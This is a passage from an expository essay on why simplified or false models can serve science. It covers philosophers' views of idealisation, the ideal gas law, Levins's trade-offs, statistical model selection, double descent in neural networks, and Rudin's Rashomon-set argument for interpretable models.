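Strevens defends the false parts by arguing that they concern only things that made no difference. Under Boyle's law, for example, the pressure of a gas at constant temperature doubles when its volume halves. Physicists often explain this with a model in which the molecules never collide. Real molecules collide all the time, but Strevens argues that the gas would obey Boyle's law either way. The model is also more informative than one that leaves collisions unspecified, because by setting them to zero the physicist signals that they make no difference. Someone who knows how to read the model therefore doesn't form a false belief about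 why the law holds.

In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik allows idealisations to distort even things that made a difference. Biologists often study natural selection with models of infinitely large populations, which remove the effect of chance on how common a gene becomes. In a real population of fifty birds, chance may have mattered a great deal. On Strevens's view, the model then distorts a relevant cause, but Potochnik thinks it can still serve a biologist who wants to understand what selection contributed. She thinks that science aims at understanding more than at truth, and that people, whose minds are limited, can often understand a complex world better through a false model.

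Only Strevens's defence reconciles simplicity with truth. Potochnik accepts a compromise between them and argues that it is worthwhile. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, distinguishes how an explanation relates to the world from how it relates to the people who use it. An idealisation can help people reason without making the explanation any truer.

### Carbon dioxide in two containers

The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. For n moles of gas at temperature T in a volume V, it gives the pressure as

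P = nRT / V

where R is a constant. The van der Waals equation corrects both simplifications. For one mole, it is

P = RT / (V − b) − a / V²

where b allows for the space the molecules take up and a for their attraction. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.043 litres and a is about 3.59, with pressure in atmospheres and volume in litres. Here are the pressures for one mole at 300 K, which is about 27 °C.

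| | In 25 litres | In 1 litre |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 0.985 atm | 24.6 atm |
| Van der Waals equation | 0.981 atm | 22.1 atm |
| Difference | 0.4% | 11% |

The van der Waals equation is also an approximation, so the last row measures the gap between two models, not the exact error. The gap grows because the molecules are closer together in a smaller volume. In 25 litres they take up less than 0.2 per cent of the space by van der Waals's measure, and they attract one another very weakly. In 1 litre they take up about 4 per cent, and attraction lowers the pressure by 3.6 atmospheres.

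Even in the small container, how much the omission matters depends on the question. If someone squeezes the gas from 25 litres to 1 and asks why the pressure went up, the ideal gas law gives a good answer. The same molecules hit a smaller area of wall more often. But the law predicts that the pressure rises by a factor of 25, while the van der Waals equation predicts 22.6. The ideal gas law can't explain why the factor is 22.6 rather than 25, because it assumes that molecules don't attract each other, and this attraction is responsible for the difference. Strevens's defence covers only the first use of the law.

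A practical question can be just as demanding. If someone reads 22.1 atmospheres off the gauge of the 1-litre container and uses the ideal gas law to calculate how much gas is inside, they get 0.90 moles instead of the correct 1 mole.

Correcting only one of the falsehoods can make the prediction worse. If we allow for the size of the molecules but still ignore their attraction, the predicted pressure in 1 litre is 25.7 atmospheres, which is further from 22.1 than the ideal gas law's 24.6. The ideal gas law comes closer because the errors from its two simplifications partly cancel.

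### Levins on general, realistic and precise models

The biologist Richard Levins thought that his field couldn't avoid such compromises (*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, 1966). In his view, a complete model of interacting species might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers couldn't solve the equations, and even if they could, the solution would mean nothing to us.

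Biologists therefore had to simplify, and Levins claimed that a manageable model can't maximise generality, realism and precision together. He described three strategies:

- Fishery biologists often give up generality. They model one population in detail and make precise predictions about it.
- Physicists who move into biology often give up realism. They use general equations that ignore, for example, delays between cause and effect, and they hope that the errors will cancel.
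- Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They predicted that one quantity would be greater than another without saying by how much.

Levins also held that whether a simplification is legitimate depends on the question. Early geneticists knew that environments change, but they assumed a constant one because they were asking whether weak natural selection could cause evolution at all. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect lies between the effects of those two constant values, so modelling the variation would only have complicated the answer. The same assumption was useless to later biologists who asked about the effects of a changing environment.

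Levins compared models that made different false assumptions to find out whether a result depended on those assumptions. In three of his models, species in an uncertain environment evolved to live in a wider range of conditions. One model had two distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of habitats, and a third added a simple genetic mechanism. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. The philosopher Michael Weisberg argues in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) that the main point of Levins's article was to justify this use of multiple idealised models.

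Other results hold in one model but not in another. In a standard model of population growth, populations that can grow faster end up smaller on average when the environment varies, because they also crash faster. Levins showed that adding predators can reverse this. Suppose the environment can support 1,000 animals and predators kill 10 per cent of the population each year. A population that can grow by 50 per cent a year then settles at 800, and one that can grow by 100 per cent a year settles at 900.

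Levins noticed that abstraction also has drawbacks, even when it introduces no falsehood. An environment can be uncertain because it changes over time, is patchy or produces little food. A biologist who records only "uncertainty" can predict a wide range of living conditions but can no longer tell what caused the uncertainty.

### Orzack and Sober's objection

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology (1966)*, published in 1993. They counted a model as more general if it applies to more real systems, and as more realistic if it takes account of more of the variables known to have an effect. They then compared two models of a population of size N:

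dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + αN²

In one model of population growth, the population grows at a constant rate r. In a second, the growth rate also depends on how crowded the population is, and α sets the strength of that effect. The second model is more general because it includes the first as the special case in which α is zero. It is also more realistic because it includes another factor. Orzack and Sober concluded that generality, realism and precision don't always compete.

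Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied that all three could increase together, only that they could all be at their maximum. Only a model below the frontier can improve in every respect, as the railway clerk's worst answer could. This reply is correct, but it doesn't prove that the three can't all be at their maximum. Levins put the burden of proof on anyone who thought a single model could be best in all respects, which is reasonable in a field as complex as ecology but isn't evidence for his claim.

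He also rejected the example. Although zero is a number like any other to a mathematician, a biologist sees a population without crowding effects as a different kind of population. With r = 0.1 and α = −0.0001, the population settles at 1,000, but with α = 0 it grows without limit. Biologists have to investigate every factor they add, even if they end up setting it to zero.

Levins argued that extra detail can even make a model less realistic. "Plants need nutrients" is general and true. If a model instead lists zinc and magnesium, the omission of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium becomes misleading. This is a problem for abstraction in general, because an explanation can contain only true statements and still mislead by what it leaves out.

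Levins's defenders have emphasised human limitations. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, reads Levins as arguing that a model that maximised all three would be unmanageable. Jay Odenbaugh, in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, argues that Orzack and Sober's logical objections miss a claim about how people build models in practice. On this reading, simplicity for the user was part of the conflict from the start. Better computers might ease the conflict, but they wouldn't resolve Levins's worry that people couldn't make sense of the solution.

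### How strong the trade-off is

John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg, in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009), distinguish trade-offs by strength:

- In a strict trade-off, improving one desideratum always makes the other worse.
- In an increase trade-off, the two can't improve together, but one can sometimes improve while the other stays the same.
- In a Levins trade-off, the two can improve together, but they can't both reach their maximum.

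They also describe a weaker relation, simple attenuation, in which improving one makes it harder to improve the other.

If Orzack and Sober's example works, it rules out a strict trade-off and an increase trade-off between generality and realism, but leaves open a Levins trade-off, the only kind Levins claimed.

Matthewson and Weisberg apply their scheme to precision and generality. Suppose a model covers every population that grows by between 10 and 50 per cent a year, and a biologist narrows this to between 20 and 30 per cent. The new model is more precise but fits fewer possible populations, so the trade-off between precision and that kind of generality is strict. But if all actual populations grow by between 20 and 30 per cent, the new model still fits every one of them, so the added precision doesn't reduce its generality across actual populations. Narrowing the range could never increase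 that generality, however.

Some conflicts aren't fixed limits. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* uses three case studies to argue that the best way to handle this trade-off depends heavily on context.

In *Dissecting explanatory power*, Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski find similar conflicts within explanatory power itself. They connect understanding with the ability to draw inferences, such as what would have happened if something had been different. They distinguish five partly independent and often conflicting ways in which an explanation can be good: it can hold up when circumstances change (non-sensitivity), be easy to grasp (cognitive salience), specify exactly what happened (precision), be factually accurate, and fit with what else we know (integration).

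The carbon dioxide in the 1-litre container illustrates two of these conflicts. The first is between precision and non-sensitivity. If the temperature falls by ten degrees, the pressure drops from 22.1 to 21.3 atmospheres, so an explanation of why it is above 20 still holds, but an explanation of why it is exactly 22.1 doesn't. The second is between factual accuracy and ease of use. With the ideal gas law, you can calculate the volume from the pressure with one division, and the same formula works for every gas. The more accurate van der Waals equation requires two constants for each gas, and you have to solve a cubic equation to find the volume.

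## Why a simpler model can predict better when data are limited

The van der Waals equation has two constants that the ideal gas law lacks, and they must be estimated from measurements. If the measurements are few and rough, the estimates may be so far off that the equation predicts worse than the ideal gas law. Simplicity then improves accuracy in predicting new cases.

A model overfits when it matches accidents in its data that won't recur in new cases. Suppose ten measurements scatter closely around a straight line. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all ten points, while a line misses most of them. But the polynomial's shape follows the scatter, so it may swing far up or down between the points, and especially beyond them. The line will usually predict the eleventh measurement better. If the measurements really follow a curve, though, no line will predict them well, however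 many measurements there are, which is called underfitting.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, divides a model's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the analyst's chosen class, such as the class of all straight lines. The estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse model in that class because the data are limited. A richer class usually lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error.

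### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians make a similar division by imagining that they could collect the data many times and refit the model each time. For squared errors, the expected error on a new case is

bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is how far the model's average prediction, over all those data sets, lies from the true average outcome. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one data set to the next. Irreducible noise is variation in the outcomes that no model could predict from the available inputs. This noise helps explain why many different models can predict about equally well.

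Suppose trips on bus route A take 30 minutes on average and trips on route B take 32. Single trips on either route have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, so the noise is 4² = 16. An analyst who knows none of this has records of a few trips on each route and wants to predict how long the next trip on route A will take. She can average the route A trips alone or pool both routes. The pooled average has an expected value of 31 minutes, so its bias is 1 minute, but it uses twice as many trips, which halves its variance.

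| Trips recorded per route | Prediction | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Route A average | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | Pooled average | 1 | 2 | 16 | 19 |
| 40 | Route A average | 0 | 0.4 | 16 | 16.4 |
| 40 | Pooled average | 1 | 0.2 | 16 | 17.2 |

With four trips per route, the pooled average predicts better, even though it rests on the false assumption that the routes are equally slow. At eight trips per route, the two methods predict equally well. Strevens defended false assumptions about things that make no difference, but this one improves the prediction even though it concerns something that does. It would not help explain why route B takes longer.

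### Akaike's criterion

The analyst can't fill in this table because she doesn't know the true averages. In 1973, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a way to use the data already collected to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source.

Philosophers had mostly thought that data can't determine the form of a curve, and that prior probabilities, simplicity or background theory had to settle it. *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (Forster and Sober, 1994) used Akaike's result to argue that data can support one form over another if the aim is accurate prediction. Norton's *Simplicity in Model Selection* calls this "quite a revelation" in a field that had treated simplicity as a matter of human insight that no mechanical rule could capture.

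The likelihood of a model is the probability (or, for continuous measurements, the probability density) that it gives to the data. Let L be the likelihood when the analyst has set the parameters to the values that fit best, and let k be the number of parameters. On Forster and Sober's reading,

estimated predictive accuracy = log L − k

where the logarithm is the natural one. Statistical software usually multiplies this by −2 and reports the result as the AIC, so a lower AIC is better.

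The penalty of one unit per parameter corrects for two effects of fitting. In large samples, and if the model's form is right, fitting a parameter raises the log-likelihood of the original data by half a unit on average, compared with using the parameter's true value. It also lowers the expected log-likelihood of a new data set of the same size by half a unit, because the fitted value partly reflects scatter that won't recur. The log-likelihood of the original data therefore overstates how well the model will fit new data by about one unit per parameter.

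Suppose an analyst compares a straight line with a fourth-degree polynomial curve. The line has three parameters: its slope, its intercept and the size of the scatter around it. The curve has six: its five coefficients and the size of the scatter.

| | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Score | Log-likelihood with ten times the data | Score with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | −50 | −53 | −500 | −503 |
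| Curve | 6 | −48.5 | −54.5 | −485 | −491 |

The curve fits the first data set better, but the line scores higher because the curve's lead in log-likelihood is only 1.5, less than the penalty of 3 for its three extra parameters. If the average fit per observation stays the same, the lead grows in proportion to the amount of data while the penalty stays fixed. The models would therefore tie with twice the data, and the curve would score higher with ten times the data.

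But the curve's lead won't always grow with the data. Three useless parameters raise the log-likelihood by 1.5 on average, which is exactly the curve's lead in the first data set, so we should expect that lead if the points really scatter around a line. In that case, it would stay near 1.5 with ten times the data, and the line would usually keep the higher score. The lead grows to 15 only if the curve has captured a real bend. The simpler model therefore loses its advantage when it leaves out something real and there are enough data to estimate it.

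### Prediction, truth and ease of understanding

Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model will predict, not whether it is true. Even if the points scatter around a line, the curve will score higher in about 11 per cent of large data sets, because three useless parameters gain more than 3 units by chance that often. This does little harm to predictions, since with plenty of data the useless coefficients come out close to zero. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the relationship is straight.

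The criterion assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the bus company changes the route, the old scores no longer apply. The criterion also covers only one kind of simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* also lists positing fewer entities or causes and giving a more unified explanation. According to Sterkenburg, philosophers now broadly agree that the lessons of such criteria are limited and that, for example, Akaike's can't reconstruct a preference for Copernicus's system over Ptolemy's.

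The number of parameters isn't a reliable measure of a model's flexibility. The family of waves y = sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, which sets how quickly the wave oscillates. For any number of points at x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, some value of α makes the wave positive at whichever points we choose and negative at the rest. One parameter can therefore match any yes-or-no labels on these points, so the family's VC dimension is infinite.

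Sterkenburg therefore builds his case for simplicity on VC dimension. If a class has VC dimension d and there are m training cases, then the gap between a model's error on those cases and its error on new ones is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

√((d − log δ) / m)

A class with ten times the VC dimension thus needs roughly ten times the data for the same guarantee. An analyst who wants a model's error on past cases to be a good guide to its error on future cases therefore has a reason to keep the class simple, even if the world isn't simple. However, the analyst can't use the theory to determine whether the class contains a good model.

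The guarantee also doesn't require a model that people can follow. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives the standard result that a smaller class of hypotheses has a lower expected error on new cases. This result depends on the size of the class, not on how simple its members are. An analyst who has only two formulas to choose from is unlikely to overfit much by picking the one that fits better, even if each is a thousand terms long and hard for anyone to understand.

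### Why very large networks can predict well

Neural networks, the models behind deep learning, can have billions of parameters, often more than they have training cases. Many can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. As developers add parameters, the error on new cases sometimes falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak tends to occur when the network is just large enough to fit all the training data. This pattern, called double descent, became well known through a 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work that found curves with any number of peaks.

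Some cases of double descent come from how researchers count parameters. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the experiments in which Belkin and colleagues used methods other than neural networks. One experiment used decision trees, which sort cases into groups called leaves. Belkin's team first added leaves to a single tree. When the tree couldn't grow any further, they added parameters by averaging the predictions of more and more trees. The second fall in error began exactly at this switch.

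Curth and colleagues then varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, adding leaves made the error fall and then level off or rise, as the traditional account predicts. Adding trees never made the error rise. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees. They also devised a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses when it predicts a new case. When they plotted the error against that measure, the double descent turned back into a U-shape. Their analysis covers trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression, but not deep networks.

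Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, offers an explanation that also covers deep networks. He recommends a flexible model with a "soft" preference for simple functions, which discourages complicated ones without ruling them out. For example, an analyst can fit a high-degree polynomial whose coefficients are w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, and add a penalty of

Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ greater than 1

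to the measure of misfit. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x but 1,024 on x¹⁰. The fitted polynomial will then be close to a line if the data lie on a line, and will use the higher powers only where they improve the fit enough to be worth the cost.

Wilson compared second-degree, ordinary fifteenth-degree and penalised fifteenth-degree polynomials on three problems, using training sets of various sizes and averaging over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial predicted as well as or better than the other two throughout. The two fifteenth-degree polynomials have the same number of coefficients, so that number can't explain why the penalised one overfits less.

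Wilson calls the bias-variance "trade-off" a misnomer, since a model like this can have low bias and low variance. Both still contribute to total error, but lowering one needn't raise the other. As with the clerk's telephone call, a new option has removed a conflict among the old ones. But the preference for simplicity has to suit the data. Sterkenburg describes how Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared a method that favours a simpler class over a more complex one with a method that treats both alike. The first method has the better guarantee if the data come from the simpler class, but the worse one if they come from the more complex class.

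A neural network can favor simple functions even if no one adds a penalty for complexity. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports the common belief that this preference comes from the training algorithm. Wilson thinks the algorithm helps but isn't necessary. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fitted the training data, and the resulting networks predicted competitively. He thinks this happens because, as a network grows, settings that produce simple, well-fitting functions take up a larger share of all possible settings. He regards the full reason for this as an open question.

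By "simple" Wilson means compressible. If C is the number of bits needed to describe a trained model in a code fixed in advance, and n is the number of training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error rate on new cases ≤ error rate on training cases + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a network has a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, and 50,000 training cases. With δ at 0.05, the added term is about 15, or 1,500 percentage points, which is useless as a limit on an error rate. If the trained network can be compressed to 8,000 bits, the term falls to 0.24. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this general kind for a network with millions of parameters that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The bound guaranteed, with 95 per cent probability, an error rate of at most 16.6 per cent.

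A network that compresses to 8,000 bits is simple in itself, but a person still can't follow it. The compression may exploit patterns among the parameters that correspond to nothing anyone would recognise. Grote and Buchholz observe that philosophers have found it hard to justify preferring simple models, whereas most people take the benefits of interpretability to be obvious. Wilson's argument helps justify the preference for simple models, but it gives no reason to expect that networks that predict well will be interpretable.

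### How flexible hypotheses spread their probability

Bayesians, who assign probabilities to hypotheses and update them on evidence, have a different argument for simplicity. The probabilities a hypothesis gives to all possible data sets must add up to 1. A flexible hypothesis allows for many data sets, so it can't give much probability to each.

Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin is fair. Its rival is that the coin has some other chance of heads, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The two hypotheses start at even odds, so the first gets no advantage for being simpler. The coin then lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

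| Tosses | Heads | Odds after the tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2.3 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 100 | 60 | 1.1 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 1,000 | 600 | over 20 million to 1 for the rival |

After ten tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis is better supported because the rival hypothesis assigned much of its probability to results that did not occur, such as nine heads or none. As with the line and the curve, the advantage disappears once there are enough data to show that the simpler hypothesis is wrong.

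This argument supports a stronger conclusion than Akaike's criterion does, because it concerns how probable a hypothesis is and not only how well it predicts. (People also tend to treat simplicity as a sign of probability, even without doing such a calculation.) But the conclusion depends on how the flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over the possible chances of heads. If the flexible hypothesis had limited the chance of heads to between 0.5 and 0.7, then 60 heads in 100 tosses would favour it by about 4 to 1.

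Wilson gives an example from a well-known textbook, in which the Bayesian calculation favours a polynomial of intermediate degree. He attributes this to the assumption that the coefficients of high powers are likely to be as large as those of low ones. If high powers are likely to have small coefficients, the calculation can favour a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree. The Bayesian argument therefore penalises hypotheses that spread their probability over data that don't occur, and these aren't always the ones with the most parameters.

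### Kelly's argument about changing course

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends simplicity without assuming that simple theories are more probable. He argues that always preferring the simplest theory compatible with the data minimizes the worst-case number of errors and changes of mind on the way to the truth.

Suppose a machine releases marbles at unpredictable times and eventually stops for good. Ann and Ben have to say how many it will release in total. Ann always answers with the number she has seen so far. Ben answers with one more than he has seen, but goes back to the number he has seen if no marble appears for a long time, since otherwise he would never reach the right answer.

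If the machine releases three marbles, Ann's answers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so she changes her mind three times. In the worst case for Ben, each marble appears just after he has stopped expecting it. His answers are then 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4 and 3, so he changes his mind seven times. Someone who guessed three at the start and stuck to it would never have changed their mind, but that would have been luck.

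Commenters in *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, object to the focus on the worst case. One says that the rules of the game, together with a maximally hostile Nature, seem designed to make the simplest answer the best strategy. Another replies that Kelly at least avoids the circularity of assuming that simple theories are more probable. In his online note *Occam's Razor*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, a friend of Kelly's, considers Kelly's argument nearly the only justification for the razor he knows of that doesn't beg the question, change the subject or make massive assumptions about the world. He still finds some features of the theorems less than compelling.

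Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that Kelly's argument gives no reason to be confident that the simplest theory describes the world correctly, and so no reason to rely on it for practical predictions. Suppose Ann has seen three marbles and has to decide whether to buy a box with room for a fourth. Kelly's argument supports answering "three" as the next step in her inquiry, but she can't use it to work out how likely a fourth marble is.

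## The argument that many equally good models include a simple one

A simple model can predict better when data are scarce, but a developer with plenty of data needs another reason to expect a simple model to do well. Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues argue that for many data sets, a great many models predict about equally well, and that among so many, at least one is probably simple.

### From Breiman's dilemma to Rudin's reply

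Breiman's 2001 article already contained both sides of the dispute. He called the existence of many about equally good models the "Rashomon effect", after a Japanese film that shows four views of the same murder. He used it to criticize statisticians who fit a model and then treat it as a description of nature. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, run the usual checks, and reach different conclusions about how the data arose.

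In the same article, Breiman argued that accurate models generally have to be complex. He gave decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His random forests, which combine many trees, predicted better, but he granted that no doctor could interpret fifty trees hooked together.

One of the published comments on the article came from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the firm Fair, Isaac. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, goes back over the exchange. Hoadley had found that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin thinks it is the norm. (Whether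 a scorecard with 27 characteristics is simple is another matter.)

Rudin attributes part of her disagreement with Breiman to what each of them counts as simple. Breiman seems to have had in mind linear models and the trees grown by CART, his 1984 program, which chooses its splits by rules of thumb. Rudin also includes trees that a modern computer has optimised as a whole, and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. For example, in a linear model of reoffending, the risk score has to rise or fall with age at a constant rate, but an additive model can let it fall and then level off, as Rudin would expect.

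### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Rudin first gave the argument informally, in her article against black boxes. In 2022, Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, made it precise. They start from a class of models, a data set and a margin θ. The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class for which

error of f ≤ lowest error in the class + θ

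where both errors are averages over the training data. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set. Suppose a class has 10,000 models and the best of them gets 20 per cent of the cases wrong. With a margin of 5 points, every model with an error of up to 25 per cent is in the set. If there are 300 of these, the ratio is 3 per cent.

The ratio depends heavily on how the analyst describes the problem. It fell when Semenova and colleagues added columns of meaningless numbers to a set of breast cancer data, and rose when they instead added copies of the six most useful columns. Neither change would have removed any short, accurate rule that already existed, or made it less accurate. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that no simple model would be accurate enough.

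### A ball of good models

The proof idea treats models as points in a space, where the distance between two models is how much their predictions differ. It has two premises:

1. The Rashomon set contains a ball of radius d, meaning some model together with every model within d of it.
2. Every complex model lies within d of some simple model.

By the second premise, a simple model lies within d of the centre of the ball. That model is therefore inside the ball, and so in the Rashomon set. If the set contains several balls that don't overlap, it contains several simple models.

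Suppose each model forecasts rain when the air pressure falls below some threshold on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model is simple if its threshold is a multiple of 10. Every threshold is within 5 of a multiple of 10. If all models with thresholds from 42 to 53 forecast well, they form a ball of radius 5.5, which must contain a simple model because its radius is greater than 5. Here, that model's threshold is 50. If only the models with thresholds from 42 to 48 forecast well, the radius is 3, and the ball contains no simple model.

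A large set of good models may not include a simple one, because the set's shape matters too. Suppose each model has two thresholds, one for pressure and one for humidity, and is simple if both are multiples of 10. Every pair of thresholds is within about 7.1 of a simple pair. If the good models form a disc with that radius, they cover 1.6 per cent of all the pairs and always include a simple one. If they are instead the models whose thresholds add up to between 94 and 97, they cover 2.9 per cent of the pairs but include no simple one, because two multiples of 10 always add up to a multiple of 10.

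The published theorem does not address this difficulty. Semenova and colleagues require only the centres of the balls to be in the Rashomon set, which guarantees simple models near the set but not in it. They also assume that the error changes by at most K for each unit of distance between models, so a simple model within d of a good one can exceed the error margin by at most K × d. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a later version of the argument in which the whole balls lie in the set, so the simple models do too.

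The argument depends heavily on the second premise. Under the same assumption about errors, applying that premise to the single best model shows that some simple model is within d of it and has an error at most K × d higher, even if no other good models exist. A large Rashomon set helps only because it may have room for a bigger ball, which allows the simple models to be further apart. If no simple models are near the good ones, the number of good ones makes no difference.

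### Are there simple models near the complex ones?

Rudin and colleagues call the second premise reasonable. They point out that shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and that any boosted-tree model is equivalent to a single deeper tree. That equivalent tree may be far too deep to follow, though. Trees can approximate almost anything if they are large enough, but the argument depends on small trees being close approximations.

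Sometimes the equally good models don't include a simple one. Suppose ten switches control a light, which is on whenever an odd number of switches are up. A decision tree needs 1,024 leaves to get every setting right. A tree that tests at most nine switches on any path is right for exactly half of the settings, because an untested switch could always reverse the answer. No small tree comes close to the correct model. But a person can state the rule in one sentence, so the premise would hold if the class of simple models included rules about counting. Anyone who uses the argument has to say which simple models they mean and give a reason to think that these are close to the complex ones.

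Semenova and colleagues also show what would follow if the simple models were a random sample of the complex ones. With 1,000 simple models, if 0.53 per cent of the complex models were good, there would be at least a 99 per cent chance that a good simple model existed and that analysts could rely on its results. With 100,000 simple models, 0.0053 per cent would be enough. They admit that the assumption is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random.

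### Three rules in place of COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, the secret program for estimating the risk of reoffending. She and her colleagues wrote a program called CORELS, which searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it prevents at least one error per hundred cases. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this list:

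1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the simple model uses only age, sex and prior offences. Rudin reports, without giving percentages, that the two are equally accurate and have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. The simple model might do better in practice, because clerks make typing errors. If they get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 per cent of the simple model's forms.

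The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because COMPAS isn't a product of machine learning. Experts designed it, and by Rudin's own account its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. The example therefore shows that a secret model has no advantage over a short public one, but the best complex model might still beat both. Rudin addresses that possibility by citing other studies of reoffending, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate.

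A more direct comparison uses credit data that the company FICO released for a competition. Entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, because the organisers didn't expect an interpretable model to do as well. Rudin and colleagues report that a neural network with eight layers predicted defaults with an accuracy of 72.2 per cent. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72 per cent, and an additive model that uses 11 of the 23 inputs reached 72.3. The network's result has a margin of 2.2 points either way, so a true difference of a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

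### Thirty-eight data sets

To find out how often large Rashomon sets occur, Semenova and colleagues took 38 data sets from a public archive and trained five kinds of model on each. Two were relatively simple (logistic regression and CART trees) and three were complex (random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines). They estimated the Rashomon ratio with a margin of 5 points. The full range of models was too large to measure, so they used decision trees with seven levels of questions and 128 leaves as a substitute.

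The ratios that Semenova and colleagues call large are only around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent because of how they sampled the trees. They drew 250,000 trees at a time, choosing the questions at random but labelling each tree's 128 leaves from the training data. They then corrected for the 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance that random labels would match all of those labels. Multiplying the reported ratios by 2¹²⁸ undoes the correction and gives the share of sampled trees that were good enough.

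| Data set | Reported ratio (%) | Share of sampled trees in the Rashomon set |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | almost all |
| Voting | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁷ | 75% |
| HTRU_2 | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁷ | 59% |
| Mammographic masses | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷ | 47% |
| Banknote | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.03% |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² | none |

For the credit card data, then, almost any questions would do, as long as the labels came from the data.

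Across the 38 data sets, whenever the ratio was large, the five kinds of model came within about 5 points of one another in accuracy, and their accuracy on new cases was within about 5 points of their accuracy in training. But similar accuracy doesn't imply a large ratio. All five did well on the banknotes and on the handwritten digits, where the ratio was tiny, though they differed widely on some other data sets with tiny ratios.

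These results support the link between large Rashomon sets and similar performance, but they can't show that choosing a simple model loses no accuracy. A margin of 5 percentage points allows one extra error in every 20 cases. That margin is also wide when one outcome is rare. If only 4 per cent of people have a disease, a model that always predicts "healthy" is wrong 4 per cent of the time, so it would be in the Rashomon set even if the best model were perfect.

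The random-sample theorem can't explain the results either. With a ratio of 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ per cent, it would take about 2 × 10³⁹ simple models to reach the 99 per cent guarantee. Simple models did well on these data sets because they are far more likely to be good than a tree with random labels. That advantage depends on the data and the simple models, and counting the good complex models doesn't explain it.

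### What noise does

Rudin and her colleagues think that noise is a main reason why so many data sets have large Rashomon sets. Their explanation comes from a 2023 paper by Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise*. When outcomes are partly random, a model's measured error varies more from sample to sample, and complex models overfit more. The analyst notices this when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models perform almost as well as the best one.

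The first steps are sound, but they depend on how much data the analyst has, since overfitting decreases as data accumulate. The last step concerns the share of models that are good, which can rise even as the number of good models falls. If a class of 10,000 models has 100 good ones and a simpler class of 500 has 50, moving to the simpler class raises the share from 1 to 10 per cent but loses half of the good models.

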